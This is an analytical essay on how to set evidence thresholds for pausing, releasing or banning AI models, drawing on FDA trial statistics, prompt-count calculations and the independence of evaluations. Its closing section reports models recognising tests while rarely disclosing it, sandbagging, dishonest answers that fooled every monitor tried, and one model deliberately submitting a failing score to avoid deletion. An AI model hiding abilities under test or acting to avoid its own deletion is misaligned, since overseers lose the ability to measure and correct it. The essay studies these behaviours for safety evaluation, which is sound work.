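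Medical researchers derived the same formula for deciding when to treat a patient, although doctors have not widely used it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who showed that a doctor should treat a disease without further tests when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. Kaur derives an equivalent rule for releasing AI models.

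Suppose a developer has finished a new model and must decide whether to release it or pause. From earlier models and benchmark scores, it estimates a 10% probability that the model is dangerous. It judges that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as a needless temporary pause. The threshold for pausing is then a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.9 units from pausing and 10 units from releasing, so the developer should pause.

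A permanent ban is different because it gives up all the model's future benefits. If a needless ban loses as much as a miss, 100 units, the probability of danger needed to justify a ban rises to 50%. At a probability of 10%, banning the model has an expected loss of 90 units, compared with 10 for not banning it, so the developer should not ban it.

The starting probability of danger, 10%, is high enough to justify a pause but too low to justify a ban. To end the pause and release the model, the developer needs further evaluations that lower the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:100, a factor of about 11. To justify a ban, the evaluations have to raise the odds to even, a factor of nine. Either decision therefore requires strong evidence.

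Kaur applies this to prompt-based tests. The example regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. If the worry is a harm rate of one in 100 and the acceptable rate is half that, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful responses before approving release. For a harm rate of one in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. Starting with a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, instead of even odds, would roughly halve both numbers.

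L should include only the harm that the action would prevent, because counting other harm can badly distort the answer. If a safeguard would stop half of all attacks, L for that safeguard is half the total damage.

The other is double counting, which Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about in medicine. It happens when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. In AI, if "dangerous" means that the model could help a novice make a weapon, most dangerous models may never contribute to an attack, so L has to reflect the chance that somebody uses one. If "dangerous" means that the model will lead to an attack, p already includes that chance, and including it in L would count it twice.

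### Error rates for different diseases

The most detailed attempt to match error rates to the harm each error causes comes from drug regulation. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whether the disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the rate that would minimise total harm to patients. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives the full method and the results for 25 leading causes of death in the US.

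Montazerhodjat and Lo's model has two kinds of drug, one that works and one that only causes side effects. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to the side effects, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. They rated how bad each disease is on a scale from 0 to 1, using 2010 US data on deaths and disability, and set the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug. They also counted the harm done during the trial, both to participants who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits for a good one. They looked for the trial size and false-positive rate with the lowest expected harm, assuming a 50% chance that the drug works.

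| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.06% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

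Pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as the side effects of a drug, so patients are better off if the FDA approves more than a quarter of useless drugs to lower the risk of rejecting a good one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average, the usual standard of approving 2.5% of useless drugs is too lenient. The 2019 version gives optimal rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

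The exact figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best false-positive rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. Using a single figure for side effects is also crude, since some drugs are much more toxic than others. The ranking of diseases is more believable than any one percentage.

The starting probability may be the hardest input to defend, because it can look like a personal opinion. The FDA's draft guidance on trials that use such probabilities treats them as information from before the study, according to the blog post *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026). A developer that starts at 10% should likewise be able to say which earlier results the figure came from.

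AI evaluators can use the method, but not the percentages. A test for an ability that could contribute to mass deaths is more like a trial for pancreatic cancer than one for diabetes, because missing a real effect is by far the worse mistake. Requiring danger to be shown twice would instead guard against false alarms, lowering their rate to about 0.06%, which is much stricter than the best rate for even the mildest of the 25 diseases.

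Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation backwards, to find the conditions under which an existing standard would be optimal. A 2.5% false-positive rate with 90% power would be optimal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. None of the 25 diseases is both that mild and that rare. The same method works for AI policies. A developer that would pause only if it were 90% sure of danger is acting as if a needless pause were nine times as bad as missing a real danger, a ratio few developers would state publicly.

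### What false alarms cost

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay on the Montazerhodjat and Lo paper, argues that regulators wrongly treat L as so large that C hardly matters. Newspapers can identify some of the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug, but when it blocks a good one, people die without anyone knowing that the drug would have saved them. The essay calls this "an invisible graveyard", and it gives the FDA an incentive to be too cautious. A needless pause on an AI model could also have invisible victims, for instance if the model would have sped up medical research.

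But AI developers have a different incentive. A company that pauses needlessly loses sales at once, while most of the damage from a miss would fall on other people. The company is therefore likely to underestimate L relative to C, whereas the essay's complaint is that the FDA worries too much about approving something harmful. The invisible graveyard is a good reason to estimate C carefully, but it does less to justify letting developers make that estimate alone.

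False alarms also damage credibility. With a bar of 1%, a developer that paused a hundred models, each with a probability just over the bar, would expect about one of them to be dangerous. Each pause might be justified, but after the first few dozen, managers and governments would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. C should include this loss of credibility. If that made C five times as large, the bar in the running example would rise from 1% to about 5%.

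Competition raises the bar further. Suppose a rival has already released a similar model, so pausing would prevent only a tenth of the harm. L falls from 100 to 10, and the bar rises to about 9%, just below the developer's 10%. If the pause also costs twice as much because customers leave for the rival, the bar rises to about 17%, and the developer should release.

Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite moved in this direction. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

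This reasoning is sound for a single company. But if every developer follows it, the first release makes the others easier to justify, and each company can truthfully say that its own pause would have made little difference. A government that can pause all of them at once should use the full L, because its action would prevent most of the harm. The right threshold for pausing can therefore be much lower for a regulator than for a company looking at the same evaluation.

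### Acting on weak evidence

Others think that developers should sometimes have to stop even if no evaluation has found danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers list and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, a developer would have to show that it had considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that testers had brought out the model's full abilities. Development would halt if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions.

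Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend these assumptions for human misuse, since testers can try to think of everything an attacker would. They see no current way to defend them for AI systems that act on their own, which might find routes to harm that no human has considered. For those systems, the proposal would amount to a halt until the science improves.

The cost threshold supports part of this. When missing a danger would do great harm, a developer should act on even a small probability of it, and a badly designed evaluation can't lower that probability. But Barnett and Thiergart don't estimate the losses from a halt, so we can't tell how small a probability is enough to justify one.

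Very large values of L also make evaluations useless. If a miss were a million times as bad as a needless pause, the bar would be about one in a million. By Kaur's calculation, if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of danger. No feasible amount of testing would then bring a model from a 10% probability of danger to below the bar. Someone who thinks a miss is that bad should argue for a ban or a different kind of evidence instead of more evaluations of this kind.

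Acting on weak evidence is easiest to defend when the action imposes little burden and can be reversed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and the company could not rule out the need. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the deployment safeguards as narrowly aimed at extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most users had little to lose. The company also said it might remove or adjust them if later tests showed the model was below the threshold. In the running example, if safeguards cost a tenth as much as a pause and prevented the same harm, their bar would be only 0.1%.

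### When nobody can agree on the costs

People will disagree about C and L, sometimes by factors of a thousand, but an evaluator can still report the probability of danger. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test cases that omit the cost of one of the two errors, where the correct answer is to give a probability, point out the missing cost and decline to decide. This is sensible for a testing organisation, but the developer can't decline to decide, because it will either release the model or hold it back, and either choice implies a cost ratio.

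People who disagree about how much worse a miss is than a needless pause can often still agree on the decision. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, sets out seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reports results across them. A developer could do the same. At a 10% probability of danger, pausing is the better choice whenever a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless pause, so someone who puts the ratio at 20 and someone who puts it at 2,000 would both pause. They would disagree if the probability were 1%, because the ratio would then have to exceed 99.

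If the answer depends on the ratio, asking the people affected may narrow the range. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used a survey in which heart failure patients chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. From the answers, they estimated how much patients would lose from each kind of wrong decision. They calculated that the best false-positive rate for a trial with 600 patients per group was 3.2%, slightly more lenient than the usual 2.5%. For more risk-averse patients, it could be below 2.5%.

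A survey about AI would be harder to run. Heart failure patients can benefit from a good device and be harmed by a bad one, so they can weigh both mistakes for themselves. With AI, the customers who would lose from a pause only partly overlap with the people an attack might harm. Few respondents could usefully judge how bad a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is, either.

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest an advisory board that would put explicit numbers on both errors. It could include patients, doctors, drug company executives and regulators. FDA officials would make the final decisions, so that no single group could game the process. A similar board for AI would need members from outside the industry for the same reason.

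Whoever sets the ratio should set it before the results come in. Otherwise, a company that wants to release a model can look at the probability and then choose a ratio that allows the release. Existing policies leave room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it has contained a dangerous capability. The policy gives no explicit threshold for pausing and doesn't define sufficient containment.

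## Calculating what one, two or three evaluations can show

Once a developer has set its bars for pausing or banning a model, it can calculate how many evaluations it needs to reach them. The calculation starts with the arithmetic behind the two-trial rule for drugs. Prasad and Makary's figure of 6 false positives in 10,000 for two trials comes from multiplying 0.025 by 0.025, which is correct only if the trials' errors are independent. If an error in one trial makes an error in the other more likely, the true figure is between 6 and 250 in 10,000, the rate for a single trial.

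### The price of a second trial

Requiring two successful trials also blocks more effective drugs. If each trial has 80% power, an effective drug passes both only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 89% power in each trial.

One large trial is more efficient than two trials half its size that must each be significant. *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings* (Held, 2019) compares requiring two significant trials with pooling their data and applying a single, stricter test. Pooling two equal trials is equivalent to running one trial of twice the size. The pooled test uses a threshold of 0.000625, instead of 0.025 for each trial, so both methods pass a useless drug about 6 times in 10,000.

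| Power of each trial | Chance that both succeed | Chance that the pooled test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 61% |
| 80% | 64% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% |
| 95% | 90% | 97% |

Berry Consultants' *The Rumored Shift to a One-Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence* (2026) estimates that a company could save about 20% of its patients this way without lowering its chance of success. The saving is justified only with the stricter threshold, because a single trial judged at the usual 0.025 passes 40 times as many useless drugs as two trials do.

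However, a single trial has no protection against its own faults. Suppose a scoring mistake guarantees a positive result. If the company runs one large trial, a useless drug always passes. If the company runs two trials and the mistake affects only one, a useless drug still has to pass the other by chance, which happens 2.5% of the time.

Pooling the results of two trials also gives up this protection, because a very strong result in one can make up for a failure in the other. Held gives an example using Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values. A trial with a p-value of 0.0001 and another with a p-value of 0.5, which is no evidence at all, together meet the two-trial standard, but two trials with p-values of 0.01 each do not.

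A re-run offers less of this protection. In a discussion summarised in the Berry Consultants article, the statisticians Scott Berry and Kert Viele argue that splitting a programme into two trials with the same design, sites and population is less informative than analysing all the data together. Likewise, analysing an uplift study and its re-run separately is less informative than pooling their data.

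### Counting successes

A rule that counts significant results can rank weaker evidence above stronger evidence. A pair of trials with p-values of 0.024 each passes, but a pair with p-values of 0.026 and 0.001 fails, even though the second pair is much stronger evidence that the drug works.

Held (2023), in *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule*, recommends adding the two one-sided p-values instead (Edgington's method). One-sided p-values count only results in the drug's favour. The drug passes if the sum is no more than 0.035. The pair of 0.024s totals 0.048 and fails, while the other pair totals 0.027 and passes. A useless drug still passes about 6 times in 10,000, but if each trial has 90% power, a good drug's chance of passing rises from 81% to 84%. Neither p-value can exceed 0.035, so one strong trial can't make up for a failed one.

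The method can also allow for a third trial. In one version, the drug passes if the first two p-values add up to 0.03 or less. Otherwise, the company can run a third trial, and all three p-values must add up to no more than about 0.11. If the first p-value alone is above that second limit, the company can stop because the drug can no longer pass. The company has to choose these limits and the maximum number of trials before it starts.

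Counting significant results becomes less reliable as the number of trials grows. If a company tests a useless drug in five trials, at least two will be significant about 0.6% of the time, nearly ten times the rate for two out of two. With 20 trials, this happens about 9% of the time, so requiring two successes out of 20 protects less against a false positive than requiring one out of one. Real programmes do include many failed trials. *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence* (van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis, 2019) reports that the FDA approved the antidepressant citalopram after five trials, two of which were significant.

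Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017), in *A simulation study of the strength of evidence*, tested how strong the evidence for a drug is when two trials are significant. They simulated sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 20 trials in which exactly two were significant, with 20 to 1,000 patients per group. They then combined the data from all the trials, including the non-significant ones, and calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the drug works than if it does nothing. Statisticians often treat a value below 3 as barely worth mentioning and a value above 20 as strong.

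The strength of the evidence varied widely. For a drug with a small real effect, tested in five trials with 20 patients per group, the Bayes factor was below 3 in 22% of simulations. With 20 trials of that size, the combined data favoured no effect 10.4% of the time. When the drug was useless and there were many trials, the data usually favoured no effect, even though every set of trials contained two successes.

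These simulations don't show how often such cases arise, because van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis kept only sets with exactly two successes. The FDA also doesn't approve drugs by counting successes alone. In the 2019 paper, van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis simulated whole programmes of two, three or five trials and compared several rules for approval. With five trials of 20 patients per group, requiring a combined Bayes factor above 50 passed slightly more good drugs and slightly fewer bad ones than requiring two significant trials. With 400 patients per group, they saw no difference. With only two trials, requiring both to succeed did about as well as using the Bayes factor.

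The choice of formula therefore matters less than including every study. For AI, the greater danger is a developer that counts only the clean results. Suppose each evaluation independently misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. A developer that runs two evaluations and needs both to be clean would release a dangerous model 4% of the time. If it runs five and needs any two to be clean, it would release a dangerous model 26% of the time, and could still truthfully report two clean evaluations.

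### Three rules for the running example

The invented uplift study had 50 novices per group, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and a miss rate of 41%. Since the developer considers a miss much worse than a needless pause, it can count weaker evidence as a positive result. If it raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the miss rate falls to about 20% without more participants.

The developer can combine several such studies in different ways:

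| Rule for treating the model as dangerous | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A single study finds danger | 10% | 20% |
| Both of two studies must find danger | 1% | 36% |
| Either of two studies suffices | 19% | 4% |
| Two of three studies must find danger | 2.8% | 10.4% |

If a model is flagged only when both studies find danger, a harmless model is wrongly flagged 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A dangerous model is flagged 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the developer misses it the other 36%. If one study finding danger is enough, the developer misses a dangerous model only when both studies miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but a false alarm from either study is then enough to flag a harmless model.

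Two out of three looks like a good compromise, since it beats a single study on both kinds of error. It also usually takes only two studies, because the developer needs the third only if the first two disagree, which would happen about 19% of the time in this example.

Held objects to this rule for drugs because one of the three trials can be completely unconvincing, or even show an effect in the wrong direction. To keep the false-positive rate at 6 in 10,000, regulators would also have to lower the threshold for each trial from 0.025 to about 0.0145. A drug with p-values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.001 would then fail, even though the combined evidence would be overwhelming.

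The two-out-of-three rule also misses too many dangerous models for this developer. If 100 out of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, and each needless pause counts as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 100, the rule leads to about 10.4 misses and 25 needless pauses, or 1,065 units of harm. Pausing all 1,000 models without testing them would cause only 900. The "either suffices" rule causes 571, and is the only rule in the table that does better than pausing every model untested. Requiring both studies to find danger, the literal copy of the drug rule, causes about 3,600.

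### From a result to a probability

Error rates describe how often a test goes wrong, but to decide about a particular model, the developer needs to know how likely that model is to be dangerous given the test's result.

Among the same 1,000 models, a single study gives a positive result for 80 of the 100 dangerous models and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A model with a positive result therefore has a 47% probability of being dangerous (80 of 170). Of the 830 models with a negative result, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%.

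The likelihood ratio makes this easier to calculate for several studies. It is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is harmless. For a positive result, this is 0.8/0.1 = 8. For a clean one, it is 0.2/0.9, or about 1/4.5. The developer multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio for each result:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

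The starting probability of 10% equals odds of 1:9. One positive result raises the odds to 8:9, which is 47%, and a second raises them to 64:9, which is 88%.

| Results so far | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One positive | 8 | 47% |
| Two positive | 64 | 88% |
| One positive, one clean | 1.8 | 16% |
| One clean | 1/4.5 | 2.4% |
| Two clean | 1/20 | 0.55% |

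The developer's thresholds were about 1% for a pause and 50% for a permanent ban. After one clean result, the probability is still above 1%, so the pause continues. A second clean result lowers it enough for release. One positive result falls just short of justifying a ban, and two are more than enough. In this example, the developer needs two evaluations to decide on either a release or a ban.

If the first two studies disagree, the probability is 16%, higher than before any testing. A clean third result would lower it to about 4%. That would be enough to release the model under the two-out-of-three rule, but not under the developer's own bar. With one positive result, it would take three clean ones to bring the probability just below 1%.

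These conclusions depend on the starting probability. One clean study is enough if that probability is about 4% or lower, and two are enough up to about 17%. A single positive result would justify a ban if the starting probability were just over 11% instead of 10%. No developer can estimate this probability that precisely, so a permanent ban shouldn't rest on one positive result that barely meets the threshold.

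The same calculation explains the FDA's caution about relying on a single trial of an unpromising drug. Suppose trials have 80% power. If half the drugs tested work, about 3% of successful single trials would be false positives. If one drug in ten works, 22% would be false positives, and requiring two successes would reduce that to less than 1%. A second trial is therefore worth much more for a drug that seemed unlikely to work.

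The threshold for a positive result also affects whether a study of the same 100 novices gives better evidence for a ban or for release. With the original 2.5% false-alarm rate, one positive result would raise the probability of danger to about 72%, enough for a ban. But the study would often miss a dangerous model at that rate, so the developer would need three clean results to release the model.

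Finally, a likelihood ratio of 8 is an average over all positive results. In the invented study, a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups would barely count as positive. A gap of that size is less than twice as likely if the model raises the success rate from 20% to 40% as if the model makes no difference. A gap of 20 points is more than ten times as likely if the model has that effect. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the gap, so that others can calculate how much the result should change their minds.

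### Failures too rare for a question set

The dangerous model in the uplift study helps 40% of novices succeed, so testing 50 people will often show a difference. Other tests look for rare failures, such as a safeguard letting through one harmful request in a thousand, so each clean result is very weak evidence of safety.

Kaur calculates how many clean responses a tester needs to rule out a given failure rate. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes all *n* independent prompts is 0.99 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 prompts, so 299 clean responses let a tester rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. At that confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean responses is about 3/*n*. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, shows only that the rate is probably below one in 174. A clean run on the largest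 of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, lowers the limit to one in 701.

The developer needs more prompts to lower its probability of danger from 10% to below its 1% threshold. The table assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one.

| Failure rate of a dangerous model | Clean prompts needed to keep the chance of a miss below 5% | Clean prompts needed to go from 10% to below 1% |
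|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 480 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 48,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 480,000 |

Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a tester could feasibly run. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 prompts would still pass a test that size 37% of the time, so no feasible test could rule out a failure this rare.

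The figure of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer with enough computing power could send a model many more prompts. Making those prompts independent is harder, because test writers often produce many from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they provide about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts, so a set of 520 provides about as much as 150 independent ones.

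Sampling several responses to the same prompt has a similar problem. In tests of Anthropic's Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the 1,640 responses were not independent trials. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, while most prompts never did. Kaur points out that readers can estimate the share of prompts that cause a failure, but not the share of responses that fail, which is closer to what users experience.

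A stricter scoring rule can reduce the number of prompts needed to test for a rare failure. If testers also count borderline responses as failures, the measured rate might rise from 1 in 10,000 prompts to 1 in 100, and a few hundred prompts would be enough. The developer would then have to show that borderline responses predict serious ones well.

### Repeating a more discriminating test

When failures are rare, improving a test is usually more efficient than lengthening it. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's previous responses. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. To provide equally strong evidence, a fixed question set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure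 if a dangerous model fails on one prompt in 1,000, and about 440,000 if it fails on one in 100,000.

Two failed campaigns cut the odds of danger by a factor of 81, and three by 729. In the running example, one failed campaign would lower the probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%, slightly above the developer's bar, and a second would lower it to 0.14%.

A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a campaign's failures informative. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row cut the odds that a model is dangerous by less than a factor of eight, which is less than a single failure of the better campaign would. Developers often report attack success rates, but these alone don't show how well the attacks distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones.

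Evaluators can also easily overcount campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. To run a second, the team has to start again with a different operator or a fresh random seed, without using anything it learned in the first. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse these calculations in their own favour.

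The 90% and 10% rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own. To measure the 90%, it needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The 10% is harder to measure because the developer needs models known to be acceptable, and it may be able to estimate only an upper limit. If a model recognises a test and hides its abilities, the campaign would also be less likely to catch it than the control suggested.

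Measuring these rates also takes repetition. If a team succeeds in nine out of ten campaigns against the control, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. If the true rate were 60%, two failed campaigns would leave the probability of danger at about 2%, and the developer would need a third failed campaign to get below its threshold.

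## Judging whether a second evaluation is independent

So far, we have calculated joint miss rates by assuming that evaluations fail for unrelated reasons. But if two teams prompt a model equally badly, both will miss the same ability, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is a shared error, a fault that affects several evaluations at once, and repeating the evaluations doesn't remove it.

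### What a shared error does to the numbers

Each study in the running example misses 20% of dangerous models. Suppose half of those misses have a shared cause, so that 10% of dangerous models pass every study of this kind. The other misses happen by chance. Each study then misses about 11% of the remaining dangerous models, which brings its total to 20%. The proportion that two studies both miss is

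0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

That is 11%, compared with 4% if all the misses were independent.

| Clean results in a row | Dangerous models missed (independent) | Probability of danger (independent) | Dangerous models missed (half shared) | Probability of danger (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.55% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
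| 5 | 0.03% | 0.006% | 10.0% | 1.8% |

With a shared error, two clean results leave a 1.5% probability of danger, which is above the developer's 1% threshold, so the pause continues. More studies of the same kind can't end it, because the joint miss rate never falls below 10%. As clean results accumulate, the probability of danger even starts to rise, because each study wrongly flags a tenth of harmless models. Only 59% of harmless models would pass five studies in a row, while a dangerous model hidden by the shared error would pass every time.

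Two clean results justify release only if shared causes account for less than about a quarter of the misses. The developer may therefore do better with a second test that misses more dangerous models, but for different reasons. If that test misses 30% of them for reasons unrelated to the first test's misses, both tests would miss only 6%. Two clean results would then lower the probability of danger to 0.8%, which is low enough for release.

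False alarms can have shared causes too. If half of them do, two positive results raise the probability of danger to about 60%, instead of 88%. This is still above the 50% bar for a permanent ban, but by much less.

In principle, a developer can measure the shared part by running both evaluations on the same positive controls, which are models known to be dangerous. If the evaluations' faults were unrelated, about four out of 100 such models would get past both, compared with about 11 in this example. Few developers could build that many controls, so evaluators mostly have to judge independence by looking at what the two evaluations have in common.

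### What evaluations have in common

Separate evaluations often use the same questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reviews the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, so any agreement between their results rested partly on one set of questions.

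Question format can also hide a difference between models. When o3 and its predecessor o1 had to pick one correct answer, both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who repeated the easier, single-answer version would probably have missed this difference too.

A second evaluation can repeat the first one's error if both use the same broken task. AISI once accidentally made a cyber task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. Another laboratory using the same set-up would also have recorded a failure, whatever the model's real ability.

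Weak elicitation is harder to notice because it causes no visible error. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Two evaluators who both stopped at 10 million tokens would have agreed on a figure that was too low.

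OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This protects against very poor set-ups. But if evaluators use nothing else, any weakness in Codex will affect all their results.

Outside evaluators also face similar limits on access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. They propose three levels:

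- Access Level 1: evaluators can query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning. They get basic information about its training and safeguards.
- Access Level 2: evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. The developer describes its own tests in detail.
- Access Level 3: evaluators can examine and change the model's internal calculations, and read the developer's full test reports and transcripts.

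Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 today. They found no case of outside evaluators getting Level 3 access to a model whose weights are private.

All three levels allow at least 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators often get less, such as about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new methods or re-run failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks and shared prompting guides, so short deadlines make their evaluations more alike as well as less thorough.

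More time can't fully replace deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that some hidden flaws are very hard to find by questioning a model, even for an evaluator who has seen all its training data. If outside teams can only question the model, they are all likely to miss these flaws.

Automated graders are another common dependency, because two evaluators who use the same AI model to mark answers will both repeat its mistakes. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output monitor the researchers tried. AISI checked its own automated monitor for cheating against examples that staff had found by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. An evaluator repeating someone else's test should at least have people mark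 a sample of the answers.

Finally, evaluators may depend on the same developer for money and permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which require evaluators to submit their findings for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. The contracts also treat anything evaluators learn from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

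In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider that last safeguard necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. They also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for much of their revenue.

A developer that controls publication could also release only the favorable results. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this has happened, but a reader who sees only approved reports can't rule it out.

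### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, for example by hiding an ability (sandbagging). A second evaluator does little to solve this, because the tendency seems to come from training. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, they reasoned more about their situation, including whether they were being tested. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes similar findings by Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5.

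Recent models often recognise tests and rarely say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Newer models also appear to act on this recognition more often. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that recognising a test appeared to shape Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report how much this changed the results, or in which direction.

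The problem also affects Chinese models, which went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But as Opus 4.6 shows, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Training may even encourage this. *where we are on evaluation awareness* points out that Anthropic accidentally trained two models in a way that may have taught them to make their written reasoning look good. Evaluators who all rely on reading that reasoning therefore share another weakness.

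Most of these figures come from tests of a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. Recognising a test distorts a capability result only if it changes the model's performance, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, although it showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% of samples without that incentive. But IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

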